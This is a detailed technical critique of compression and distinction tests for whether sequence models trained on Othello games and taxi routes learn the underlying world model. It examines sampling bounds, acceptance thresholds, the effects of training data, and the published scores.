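The number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length, so Vafa and colleagues sample suffixes instead of checking them all. A case that fails on the sample would also fail an exhaustive search, but a case that passes might have a mismatch that the sample missed. Apart from chance variation in which cases are drawn, the measured score is therefore an upper bound on the score an exhaustive search would give.

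The gap can be large for rare mistakes. If one in 20 of the model's continuations contains a mismatch, there is about a 21% chance that none of the 30 samples contains one. The samples are also drawn from the model's own probabilities, so they concentrate on its most probable moves. In the taxi version, Beckmann and colleagues specify that the model samples at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged apart from the cutoff at ε. If a mismatch can only occur after a first move with a probability of 2%, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 suffixes starts with that move.

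The order of the two prefixes also matters, because all the suffixes come from the model's predictions after s₁. If the model accepts everything after s₂ that it accepts after s₁, plus some extra suffixes, the test cannot detect the difference. In the example with the mistake about d4, a sample that starts with b2 exposes the mistake immediately if s₁ is the prefix that the model gets wrong. If s₁ is the other prefix, b2 never comes up, and only a later move such as d2 can expose the mistake.

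The upper bound applies to the score, not to how accurately the model represents the board. A model that represents the board perfectly can still fail a case if the probability of one legal move falls just above ε after one prefix and just below it after the other.

### Passing without a board

The compression test uses the rules of the game only to choose two prefixes that reach the same state. It then compares the model's behavior after one prefix with its behavior after the other, without checking whether the sampled moves are legal.

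This is why the uniform Connect-4 model passes. It accepts every suffix after every prefix, so no suffix distinguishes s₁ from s₂, and its compression precision is 1. An Othello model that gave each of the 60 squares a probability of 1/60, or about 0.017, would pass for the same reason, even though it would allow moves onto occupied squares.

A model still needs consistent output to pass this way. An untrained Othello transformer also has no information about the board, but it scored 0.00, probably because its arbitrary probabilities put different moves above the threshold after different prefixes.

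The compression test also misses consistent errors about the rules. The small Connect-4 model counts discs correctly but gives every column a height of 4. It treats any two prefixes with the same column counts alike, so it passes every case even though it regularly allows illegal moves. A test that catches this model, or the uniform model, has to use prefixes that lead to different states and compare the model's continuations with the legal ones.

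## The distinction test: different boards, different futures

The full boundary between two Othello positions is usually far too large to list, so for the distinction test Vafa and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Draw two prefixes of the same length, s₁ and s₂, from simulated random games, so that they lead to different boards, q₁ and q₂.
2. Sample 30 complete continuations from the model after s₁, as in the compression test and again with ε = 0.01. Try each one after s₂ and cut it off at the first move that the model rejects there. The suffixes that this produces are a sample of the model's boundary.
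3. Count how many of them are legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂. The share is the precision for this pair.
4. Sample 30 complete continuations from q₁ by choosing at random among the legal moves. Replay each one from q₂ and cut it off at the first illegal move. This gives a sample of the true boundary.
5. Count how many of these the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. The share is the recall.

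They repeat this for 1,000 pairs and average the results. They need the second set of samples because the model's own continuations never include a legal move that the model has ruled out. Random legal play includes such moves, and each one lowers recall.

### Two openings compared

The openings "f5 d6" and "f5 f4" differ only in White's reply. After d6, White has discs on d4, d5 and d6, and Black can play c3, c4, c5, c6 or c7. After f4, White has discs on d4, e4 and f4, and Black can play c3, d3, e3, f3 or g3. Only c3 is legal on both boards.

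The moves c4, c5, c6 and c7 therefore separate the first board from the second immediately. If Black plays c3 instead, White can answer with d3, f3, f4 or g5 on the first board, and with c4, c6, d6, e6, f6 or g6 on the second. The two lists have no move in common, so the true boundary from the first board to the second has just eight members:

{c4, c5, c6, c7, c3 d3, c3 f3, c3 f4, c3 g5}.

A random legal continuation from the first board has a 4/5 chance of being cut to a single move and a 1/5 chance of being cut to two. The more than 50 other moves in the game don't affect the score.

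To get credit for c4, the model has to give it a probability above 1% after "f5 d6" and no more than 1% after "f5 f4". Both conditions concern legal next moves, so with suffixes this short, the distinction test is close to a test of next-move legality. It is stricter, though, because it also covers moves that the model does not rank first and penalizes the model for ruling out legal ones.

### Random pairs are easy to separate

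Most pairs in the real test probably have short distinguishing suffixes too. Vafa and colleagues do not report the lengths of their Othello suffixes, so this is an inference from the rules. After 30 moves, half of the 60 playable squares are full. If two games filled their squares independently, about half of the legal moves on one board would land on an occupied square of the other. Real games overlap more, because play spreads outwards from the centre, but many legal moves on one board would still be impossible on the other.

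A model could therefore get some credit without tracking the colour of any disc. Suppose it accepts every empty square. In the opening example, it separates the two boards on only one of the eight suffixes, "c3 f4", because f4 is already taken on the second board. Later in the game, more squares are full on one board and empty on the other, so its recall would rise. Its precision would stay low, since most empty squares are not legal moves. The same model passes the compression test every time, because two prefixes that reach the same board have filled the same squares.

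Boards with the same squares filled are harder to tell apart. The two openings above can continue to "f5 d6 c3 f4" and "f5 f4 c3 d6", the same four moves in a different order. The resulting boards differ only on d5 and e4, so this is not a transposition. On the first board d5 is white and e4 is black, and on the second the colors are swapped. Black has seven legal moves on the first board (c5, c6, d7, e6, f3, f6 and g4) and five on the second (d3, d7, f3, f6 and g4).

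| From | To | Legal moves | Also legal on the other board | Chance of a one-move suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f5 d6 | f5 f4 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| f5 d6 c3 f4 | f5 f4 c3 d6 | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| f5 f4 c3 d6 | f5 d6 c3 f4 | 5 | 4 | 20% |

In the last row, the first move is legal on both boards in four out of five random continuations. If the same fraction of moves stayed legal on the other board at every turn, the average distinguishing suffix would be five moves long. The model that tracks only filled squares has zero recall on this pair in both directions.

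Random sampling also gives short suffixes more weight than the definition of recall does. The definition counts every suffix in the boundary once, and when two boards share many legal moves, most of those suffixes are long. A one-move suffix such as c5 has a 1/7 chance of appearing in each sample, while any particular long suffix is very unlikely to appear in any of the 30.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues noticed a related problem. Two sequences drawn at random from game records almost never lead to the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could appear to recognize boards just by comparing lists of moves. They therefore listed all legal ten-move openings, picked a board that came up many times, and used only the 210 legal reorderings of the moves that lead to it.

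They used these openings in their random-label experiment. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.62 for giving different boards different labels. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.84, although scattered predictions can also raise this score. The trained transformer's top-ranked move was legal in 99.9% of positions. These scores cannot be converted into distinction precision or recall. The 210 openings would also give the distinction test a harder set of pairs.

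Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to output the board. When the network got it wrong, the predicted board often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. One-move suffixes cannot detect these errors.

### Different boards with the same future

Some pairs of different boards have no distinguishing suffix at all. The simplest case is two finished games, since no move can follow either.

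Boards can also have the same future while there is still a move to play. Suppose two boards each have h8 as their only empty square, and on each board at least one player can legally play there. The only possible continuation is then "h8", whatever the colours of the other discs and whoever's turn it is. If the player to move cannot play h8, they pass and the opponent plays it, which gives the same record as long as passes are left out.

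The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees a distinguishing suffix only for two different states of the minimal automaton. Vafa and colleagues write that two different states must have a true boundary, but their Othello test samples boards, and the minimal automaton merges some different boards into a single state.

For a merged pair, recall is undefined (0/0), and the model's boundary should be empty, as in the compression test. A model that treats the two boards alike makes no mistake about the rules, although a board probe would count an error if the network's activations no longer distinguished the two boards.

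Such pairs should be rare, but their frequency depends on how the test chooses prefix lengths. If every length from 1 to 60 were equally likely, about one pair in 60 would consist of two full boards. Counting those pairs as zero recall would limit a perfect model's recall to about 0.98. The synthetic model's recall rounds to 1.00, so the code probably leaves these pairs out, gives them full credit or hardly ever draws them.

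### Listing the boundary for taxi routes

In the taxi test, Vafa and colleagues find the true boundary without sampling. They check every continuation of up to five moves and keep the minimal ones that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second. This is practical because the map has only about 2.15 exits per intersection (9,846 one-way connections between 4,580 intersections), so a typical intersection has around 2.15⁵, or 46, legal five-move routes. Othello positions often have ten or so legal moves, which would give about 100,000 continuations of the same length.

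Listing finds every distinguishing suffix of up to five moves but none that are longer. Sampling complete Othello games can find suffixes of any length but misses most long ones. Both tests measure precision the same way, using 30 complete continuations from the model.

A test limited to five moves can miss differences between states in some systems but not in others. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* calls a system k-observable if any two histories that give the same probabilities for the next k tokens also give the same probabilities for the entire future. For legal moves, the matching condition would be that any two states with the same legal continuations up to five moves long also have the same legal continuations of every length.

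The taxi system does not quite meet this condition. A taxi state consists of the current intersection and the destination, and a route may stop only at its destination. Two taxis at the same intersection, both with more than five moves to go, have the same legal moves for the next five steps even if their destinations differ. This hardly affects the scores, because only about one in 4,580 randomly drawn pairs of states shares an intersection. Vafa and colleagues found similar results with limits above five.

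### Good distinction with poor compression

Vafa and colleagues trained taxi models on three kinds of route: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths (computed on a map with randomly altered street lengths), and random walks. The table shows the scores on the two tests alongside next-move legality and the accuracy of a linear probe for the current intersection.

| Model | Next-move legality | Probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
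|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Legality is the same to two decimal places for all three trained models, and their probe scores are all above 0.9, but distinction recall ranges from 0.20 to 1.00. The random-walk model was trained on the most data, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million shortest paths, and it was larger than the shortest-path model (1.5 billion parameters compared with 89 million).

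Size does not seem to be the main reason for the difference. Beckmann and colleagues examined a smaller random-walk model, with 48 layers of width 384, that has about as many parameters as the shortest-path model, with 12 layers of width 768. They could read 99.7% of intersections from the random-walk model's activations with at least 90% accuracy, but only 12.7% from the shortest-path model's. They did not run the distinction test on either model. The 12.7% also suggests that the shortest-path model's probe score of 0.91 may depend heavily on a limited number of busy intersections, but this is uncertain because the two figures come from different methods.

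The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly but fails half of the compression cases. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A distinction score is an average over suffixes, so a few wrong suffixes lower it only slightly, whereas a single mismatch among 30 suffixes fails a compression case. If each suffix independently had a 2.3% chance of a mismatch, about half of all compression cases would fail (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). The same error rate in the distinction test would lower the score only to about 0.98.

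The two tests also examine different parts of the continuation. The compression test checks every move up to the destination, which can be more than 80 moves away. The distinction test stops at the first separation, and two random intersections usually separate within a few turns. Errors late in a route can therefore sharply lower the compression score while barely affecting the distinction scores.

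### Good compression with poor distinction

A model that pools all states, such as the uniform Connect-4 model, has a compression precision of 1 and a distinction recall of 0.

The random-walk model comes close to this pattern if the acceptance threshold is low enough. With ε set to one in a million, Vafa and colleagues measured a compression precision of 0.99 and a distinction recall of 0.11. At this threshold, the same network counts as accepting many illegal moves to which it gives a tiny probability.

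Distinction precision still stayed at 0.99. A likely reason is that precision does not penalize a model for rejecting a suffix too late. If a suffix becomes illegal from q₂ at its second move and the model rejects it only at the fifth, the five-move suffix is still legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂, so it counts as correct for precision. The two-move suffix counts as a miss for recall, because the model accepts it after both prefixes. High distinction precision alone is therefore weak evidence that a model separates states at the right point.

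The compression and distinction scores can also rank two models in opposite orders. Vafa and colleagues gave large language models puzzles about three people and three seats, in which each statement rules out some of the seating arrangements. Two lists of statements lead to the same state if they leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-3.5 scored 0.33 on compression and 0.18 on distinction recall, while GPT-4 scored 0.21 and 0.56. GPT-4 was much better at telling different lists apart but worse at treating equivalent ones alike, though the compression gap is only about twice its standard error. GPT-4 also solved every puzzle whose statements left only one possible arrangement.

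A compression score therefore needs another measure beside it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports compression scores from 0.32 to 0.71 for four taxi models, but no distinction scores. At least 97% of each model's routes were valid, even for unfamiliar pairs of start and destination. A model that treated all intersections as the same could not achieve this. But valid routes do not show whether a model also allows the legal turns it did not take, which distinction recall would show.

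## What the two Othello transformers scored

Vafa and colleagues ran the compression and distinction tests on the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, and on an untrained network for comparison. Each test used 1,000 samples.

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
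| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model that follows the rules exactly would score 1.00 in every column. All standard errors are 0.01 or less, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between the championship and synthetic models.

### What the scores mean for play

Suppose players in two separate games reach the same board by different move orders, and a program uses the championship model to list their legal moves. At some later point, the program would almost always allow one player a move that it denied the other. The model's score of 0.00 is rounded, so up to four of the 1,000 pairs may have passed. With the synthetic model, about 20 pairs failed.

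Distinction recall measures how often a model correctly classifies, on both boards, a continuation that is legal on one and illegal on the other. The championship model averaged 27%. It can miss a continuation by rejecting a legal move on the first board or by allowing the whole continuation on the second. The score does not separate these errors, though training on strong players' games would encourage the first.

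The championship model's precision of 0.65 means that about two-thirds of the continuations it accepted on one board and rejected on another were actually legal on the first and illegal on the second. The others were illegal on the first board or legal on both.

The untrained network's recall of 0.14 may look odd for a network that has learned nothing, but arbitrary probabilities can produce it. Suppose a network accepts any given suffix with probability a, independently after each prefix. Its recall is then

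a(1 − a),

which reaches a maximum of 0.25 when a is 1/2. A network that flipped coins could therefore come close to the championship model's 0.27. It could not match the championship model's precision, which is 0.65 against 0.02 for the untrained network. The championship model has clearly learned something that helps it tell boards apart, but its recall alone would be poor evidence of that.

### Next-move legality and the board probe

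The three networks rank in the expected order on the older checks. The table lists their compression scores alongside next-move legality and the accuracy of the best hidden-layer probe that Li and colleagues trained.

| Model | Next-move legality | Probe accuracy | Compression precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.71% | 74.6% | 0.00 |
| Championship | 94.83% | 90.6% | 0.00 |
| Synthetic | 99.99% | 98.3% | 0.98 |

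Vafa and colleagues write that the existing checks show the two trained models "performing similarly", but they give no legality or probe scores for Othello, and Li and colleagues' figures do not support the claim either. The championship model's illegal-move rate is 5.17% and the synthetic model's is 0.01%, which is about three illegal moves per 60-move game compared with one every 170 games or so. The probe got about six of the 64 squares wrong on the championship model and about one on the synthetic model.

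The legality scores therefore already ranked the two models in the same order as the new tests. These scores look similar only when expressed as percentages correct, because 95% and 100% both seem high next to the untrained network's 7%.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) goes further than Vafa and colleagues, citing the championship result as evidence that legality and board decoding can both be near-perfect in a model that has probably memorized patterns in its training games. But neither score is near-perfect for the championship model. The taxi models are better evidence that a model can score well on legality and still fail another test, because their legality was almost perfect and their compression was poor.

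The compression test also misses differences between models at the bottom of its scale. The championship model and the untrained network both score 0.00, although the championship model usually picks a legal move and the untrained network hardly ever does.

The legality rates and the new scores also come from different games. Li and colleagues appear to have tested each model on held-out games of the kind it was trained on. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) explicitly tested a similar network this way and found an illegal-move rate of 5.6% on tournament games, close to Li and colleagues' 5.17%. The compression and distinction tests use random games for both models, so the championship model's legality rate on those games may well be lower than 94.83%.

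### Replacing some of the moves

Vafa and colleagues also ran a detour test, which checks whether a model keeps making legal moves after a move it did not choose. The model plays its top-ranked move at each turn, but with a fixed probability the tester replaces that move with another legal one, either picked at random or the legal move the model ranks lowest. The table shows the share of games that stayed legal throughout.

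| Model | Replacement | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | Random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship | Lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic | Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic | Lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The championship model's perfect score without replacements is surprising. If 5.17% of its choices were illegal, fewer than one game in 20 would be legal throughout. The score is probably perfect because a model that always takes its top-ranked move plays the same game every time from the same start. Vafa and colleagues do not say whether or how they varied the starting positions, so the 1.00 may come from one legal game, or a few, counted many times.

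The score of 0.66 at a 1% replacement rate also needs some unpacking, because many of those games had no replacements. If about 58 moves in each game can be replaced, the share of games left untouched is

0.99⁵⁸ ≈ 0.56.

Those games should all be legal, as they are at 0%. The remaining 44% of games had at least one replacement, and they account for only 0.10 of the 0.66. The share of them that stayed legal is therefore

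(0.66 − 0.56) / 0.44 ≈ 0.23,

or roughly a quarter.

This estimate is rough because the published standard error of 0.05 implies about 100 games per cell, of which only about 44 had a replacement. A 95% interval for the share that survived runs from almost zero to about 45%. Pooling the random and lowest-ranked replacements gives 28%, with an interval of about 13% to 42%. Some "random" replacements may also have been the move the model had already chosen. If that happened one time in ten, the share for random replacements would fall from 23% to 17%.

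A model can finish a game legally without having recovered from a replacement, because a replacement near the end leaves few moves on which to make an illegal move. For example, if the championship model always made its first illegal move 13 moves after a replacement, about 22% of the games with one replacement would still finish legally.

Vafa and colleagues write that the championship model "fails immediately" under detours. At a 1% replacement rate, two-thirds of the games stayed legal, so the phrase is too strong for the test as a whole, but it fairly describes most of the games that had a replacement. At 10%, almost every game had at least one replacement, and only 5% stayed legal.

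The 50% column gives a rough idea of how often the championship model errs in unfamiliar games. The tester supplies half the moves, all legal, so the model chooses only about 29. If mistakes are independent and equally likely throughout, a survival rate of one game in 100 implies that about 15% of those choices are illegal. With so few surviving games, anything from 10% to 25% is plausible. The average error rate would be higher still if some games were much harder for the model than others. Even the low end is about twice the 5.17% that Li and colleagues measured.

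The synthetic model does not get noticeably worse as the replacement rate rises. Across the eight cells with replacements, about 18 of 800 games contained an illegal move. At the model's ordinary error rate of 0.01%, we would expect about four. The excess may arise because the model's top-ranked moves make up half or more of each game, so the games are not quite random.

The detour test uses only the model's top-ranked moves, so a model could pass it while ruling out many legal moves. Its results can also differ from those of the compression test. The taxi model trained on random walks failed half its compression cases, yet 97% of its routes stayed valid when Vafa and colleagues replaced half its turns at random. That robustness matches its near-perfect distinction scores much better than its compression score. In Othello, the synthetic model does well on both the compression and distinction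 tests and the championship model does poorly on both, so the detour results cannot show which of the two better predicts robustness.

### Illegal moves in the synthetic model's own games

The synthetic model sometimes makes illegal moves despite its high scores. Cao and colleagues had a converted copy of it generate 1,000 games. They chose the first move uniformly at random from the four legal openings and sampled every later move from the model's probabilities, including very unlikely moves. In 11.5% of the games, the model made at least one illegal move by move 59. In the detour test, where the model always took its top-ranked move, it made an illegal move in about 2% of games.

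Cao and colleagues also plotted the probability of an illegal move over the course of the game. It reaches 7.1% at move 58. Their main text describes this as the probability that the next move is illegal, but their appendix defines the curve as the chance that at least one move so far has been illegal:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ).

Here pₜ is the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves at move t.

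The appendix's definition fits the reported game counts better. Games leave the calculation at their first illegal move, and 891 were still in it at the last point on the curve. Since 885 games were entirely legal, only about six seem to have had their first illegal move after that point. A 7.1% chance of an illegal move at move 58 alone would have led to illegal moves in about 63 games.

On this reading, the model gives illegal moves a total probability of about 0.13% per move on average. Even if that probability stayed constant, the curve would rise, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with every move. The 7.1% alone is therefore not evidence that the model gets worse towards the end. It is lower than the 11.5% partly because the calculation leaves out the last few moves and all positions in which the player has to pass.

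These errors are compatible with near-perfect test scores. An illegal move with a small probability is hardly ever the model's top choice, so it barely affects next-move legality or the detour test. It can also fall below the 1% threshold of the compression and distinction tests. For example, if the model gave illegal moves a total probability of 7.1% at one turn, spread evenly over eight squares, each would get only about 0.9%.

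Both tests can also miss illegal moves above the threshold. The compression test misses them if the model accepts them after both prefixes, and the distinction test probably seldom reaches the end of the game.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the synthetic model recovers the true game, which reasonably describes its behaviour when moves given a probability below 1% are removed. Sampling from its full probabilities, as Cao and colleagues did, should produce an illegal move in about one game in nine.

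### Style of play and number of games

Vafa and colleagues conclude from the Othello and taxi results that models trained on random data recover more of the underlying structure than models trained on real-world data. The Othello comparison cannot establish this by itself, because the synthetic model was also trained on far more games.

Yuan and Søgaard partially checked the effect of dataset size by training a network with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on different numbers of games. The table shows the network's illegal-move rates on held-out games of the same kind.

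| Training games | Tournament games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| 200,000 | not applicable | 13.6% |
| 2 million | not applicable | 10.4% |
| Full set | 5.6% | under 0.1% |

With 200,000 random games, more than in the two tournament archives combined, the network still made an illegal choice in 13.6% of positions. This suggests that much of the synthetic model's 99.99% legality comes from the size of its training set. It does not show that tournament games are better training data, since each column uses its own test games and random games may be harder to predict. Vafa and colleagues did not test a synthetic model trained on about 112,000 games, as the championship model was, so such a model's compression score could be anywhere between 0.00 and 0.98.

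The taxi results suggest that the style of the training data matters more than its size. The model trained on noisy shortest paths was much larger than the shortest-path model and had more than ten times as many routes (31 million), but it scored about the same on both tests. The model trained on random walks scored much better, although its training set was larger still.

The test games also favour the synthetic model, because both tests use random games like those it was trained on. Random detours push a game further from tournament play. A championship model could treat transpositions between common tournament openings consistently and still score 0.00 on pairs of openings it had rarely or never seen.

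To separate these influences, one would need to train one Othello model on tournament games and another on the same number of random games, then test both on prefixes of each kind. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on random and curated datasets of several sizes, including 500,000 games of each kind.

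## Likely moves, legal moves and the acceptance threshold

Tournament players and random players obey the same rules but choose very different moves, and that difference alone could cause two models to score differently on the compression and distinction tests. Next-move legality depends only on a model's top-ranked move, while the compression and distinction tests depend on every move the model gives a probability above the acceptance threshold, ε = 0.01. A model that predicts strong players well could rank a legal move first in every position and still give many other legal moves probabilities below the threshold.

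### What a perfect predictor would learn

Li and colleagues trained both Othello models to minimize cross-entropy. Each time move a follows prefix s in a training game, the model pays a penalty of −log m(a | s), which is small if it gave the move a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. If players choose a after s in a share p(a | s) of games, the average penalty after s is

−Σₐ p(a | s) log m(a | s).

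This average is smallest when m(a | s) = p(a | s) for every move, so a perfect predictor reproduces how often players choose each move. It gives illegal moves probability zero only because players never make them.

A player choosing uniformly at random among n legal moves plays each with probability 1/n. Othello has 60 playable squares, so this probability is never below 1/60, or about 0.017. If a model predicts such games perfectly, a threshold of ε = 0.01 therefore admits every legal move and no illegal ones.

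This assumes that each move in the synthetic model's training games was chosen uniformly from the legal moves, as both Nanda and Cao et al. describe. If every complete game was equally likely instead, as Li et al. write, a legal move would have a probability below 1% whenever it led to fewer than 1% of the games still possible. The synthetic model's recall of 1.00 suggests that this was rare.

In expert games, by contrast, players rarely choose some of the legal moves. Suppose strong players have ten legal moves in a position and choose one of three good ones in 97% of games. The other seven share the remaining 3%, so at most two of them can have a probability above the 1% threshold. A perfect predictor of these players would therefore reject at least five of the ten legal moves, although its top-ranked move would always be legal.

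Balogh and Jelasity point out that training on the moves of strong players does not let a chess model distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones. They trained half of their chess models on a different target, which spreads probability evenly over the squares holding a movable piece and then over that piece's legal destinations. With this target, rare legal moves no longer look like illegal ones, even when the games come from experts.

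Applying this to the Othello scores is an inference, because Vafa and colleagues do not report how many legal moves the championship model assigns a probability below 1%. The examples below therefore show only what could happen to a perfect predictor.

The taxi models provide some evidence on the 1% cutoff. Beckmann and colleagues passed each network's internal vector for each intersection through its output layer and listed the turns with a probability above 1%. For the model trained on random walks, the list matched the legal turns exactly at 99.4% of intersections, compared with 18.1% for the shortest-path model and 22.3% for the noisy shortest-path model. A preference for efficient routes may explain part of this gap, but the two shortest-path models also represent individual intersections poorly, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

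### Distinction without a mistake about the rules

The openings "f5 d6" and "f5 f4" show how preference affects the distinction scores. Suppose, using invented percentages, that after "f5 d6" tournament players choose c3 in 60% of games, c4 in 30%, c5 in 9%, c6 in 0.6% and c7 in 0.4%. Suppose also that White almost always answers c3 with d3 or f4, and chooses each of the other two legal replies, f3 and g5, in less than 1% of games.

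The true boundary from the first board to the second has eight members:

{c4, c5, c6, c7, c3 d3, c3 f3, c3 f4, c3 g5}.

A perfect predictor accepts c4, c5, "c3 d3" and "c3 f4" after the first opening and rejects the other four as too rare. It correctly rejects all eight after the second opening, so its recall is 4/8. Sampling legal continuations at random gives the same expected recall, because c4 and c5 make up two-fifths of the samples and the two accepted replies to c3 make up another tenth.

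The loss in recall compounds with suffix length, because the model has to accept every move in a suffix. If a predictor accepts half of the legal moves in each position, it accepts about half of the one-move suffixes, a quarter of those with two moves and an eighth of those with three. A predictor that represents the rules correctly could therefore have a recall as low as the championship model's 0.27.

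Players' preferences can also lower precision. Suppose players choose c3 in 0.5% of games after "f5 f4". The predictor then accepts c3 after the first opening and rejects it after the second, although the move is legal on both boards. After the cutoff removes c6 and c7, c3 makes up 60/99 of the model's sampled first moves, so precision falls to about 0.39. If players chose c3 in 2% of games instead, precision would be 1.00, even though the rules and the quality of the prediction would be the same.

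### When the same board gets different moves

A preference for good moves does not by itself lower the compression score. A program that always plays the best move, and breaks ties by a fixed rule, gives that move a probability of 1 and every other legal move 0, however the game reached that board. It would pass every compression case even though it rejects most of the legal moves.

Compression suffers when the choice of move depends on how the players got there. In human games it may, because the opening moves are a clue to who is playing. Take again the transposition in which Black plays c3 and c4 in opposite orders:

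f5 d6 c3 d3 c4

f5 d6 c4 d3 c3

If White answers f3, Black can legally play d2 after either order. Suppose there are two kinds of Black player. Adventurous players choose d2 here in 2% of games, and cautious players in 0.2%. Of those who play c3 first, 70% are adventurous, compared with 30% of those who play c4 first. The share of games in which Black plays d2 is then

after c3 first: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.2% = 1.46%,

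after c4 first: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.2% = 0.74%.

A perfect predictor gives these probabilities. At ε = 0.01, it accepts d2 after the first order and rejects it after the second, so it fails the case if a sampled suffix begins "f3 d2". Its probabilities are still correct, because the earlier moves carry information about whether this player will choose d2, even though the board determines whether d2 is legal.

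A single borderline move would not matter much on its own. If each suffix had one chance to include a move like d2, at least one of the 30 suffixes would include it about 36% of the time (1 − 0.9854³⁰). With ten such moves possible in each suffix, the figure is about 99%. Both figures assume that the tester samples from the prefix after which these moves are more likely. If it samples from the other prefix, these moves never come up, although other borderline moves may.

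Neither Li and colleagues nor Vafa and colleagues provide data on whether tournament players differ in this way, so for Othello this remains a possibility. One of the taxi datasets has the property by construction. Vafa and colleagues generated its noisy shortest paths from 50 versions of the street map with different artificial traffic delays, so a route is evidence of which version produced it. Suppose one route to an intersection is the quickest in ten versions, another route to the same intersection is the quickest in ten others, and turning north is the best next move in one of the first ten and none of the second ten. If all versions are equally likely, a perfect predictor assigns that turn a probability of 10% after the first route and 0% after the second, and so fails the compression test.

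This argument does not apply to the other taxi models. The shortest way from an intersection to a given destination is the same however the taxi reached the intersection, so a perfect predictor of shortest paths would treat two routes to that intersection alike. For random walks, the only useful information is the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far, and the two prefixes in a compression case share all three. A perfect predictor of random walks would therefore score 1.00 at any threshold. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 reflects real errors in its predictions, though some may be tiny differences in probability that fall on either side of the 1% threshold.

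### Boards that tournament players rarely reach

The tests also use Othello boards from random games, and most shared boards in the compression test come from the first seven or eight moves. Even if all the championship model's training games had opened differently, they would cover only 29% of the legal ways to play the first eight moves. Tournament players repeat popular openings, so the real coverage must be much lower.

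For a prefix that never occurs in the training games, p(a | s) is undefined, and cross-entropy sets no target for the model's output. The network's prediction then depends on how it generalizes from other games. The comparison with a perfect predictor of expert play is therefore not valid on many of the tested boards, and a failure on one of them could come from an unfamiliar opening, a strategic preference or an incorrect representation of the board.

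*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* gives a hint about the unfamiliar openings. The paper took a model trained on real games, tested it on random legal sequences, and used the model's attention to calculate how confidently one could infer which earlier moves had led to which later ones. The model tended to predict legal moves where this confidence was high and illegal ones where it was low. The errors were thus connected to how the network processed the particular sequence, and a threshold could not have produced them.

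The detour test also avoids the threshold, because it uses only the model's top-ranked moves. The championship model made illegal moves in most games where a move was replaced, so its errors are not limited to rejecting legal moves as unlikely.

### Changing the threshold

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threshold matters. They repeated their taxi tests with other values of ε and with two other acceptance rules. Under top-k, the model accepts its k highest-ranked moves. Under top-p, it accepts the smallest set of top-ranked moves whose probabilities add up to more than p. The table gives their results for two of the three taxi models.

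| Acceptance rule | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| ε = 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| ε = 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| top-p, p = 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
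| top-p, p = 0.999 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| top-k, k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| top-k, k = 2 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| top-k, k = 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that their findings are stable, with no model recovering the street map under any rule and the random-walk model doing best. The table supports the first finding. Raising ε to 0.10 keeps the random-walk model's recall at 1.00 but cuts its compression score to 0.16. When ε is one in a million, its compression score is 0.99 but its recall is only 0.11.

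The size of the failure depends on the threshold much more than the verdict does. At ε = 0.0001, the random-walk model passes 79% of compression cases, compared with 50% in the main results, and its recall is 0.97. Vafa and colleagues did not test any value between 0.0001 and 0.000001, where compression might rise further before recall collapses. The ranking of the models also depends somewhat on the threshold, since the shortest-path model has the higher recall at the lowest value.

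The top-k results add little, because no model could pass under that rule. The median intersection has two exits, so even a perfect model must accept illegal moves there when k = 4 and reject a legal one when k = 1. Only a rule that lets the number of accepted moves vary can match the legal moves everywhere.

For the shortest-path model, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises recall only from 0.18 to 0.29, and another hundredfold reduction adds nothing. The training data may be part of the reason. A legal turn that is never on the shortest route to a destination never appears in the data, just like an illegal turn. A perfect predictor would give both a probability of exactly zero, so no threshold could separate them. In tournament Othello, players may occasionally choose almost any legal move in a common position, so a lower threshold has more room to help.

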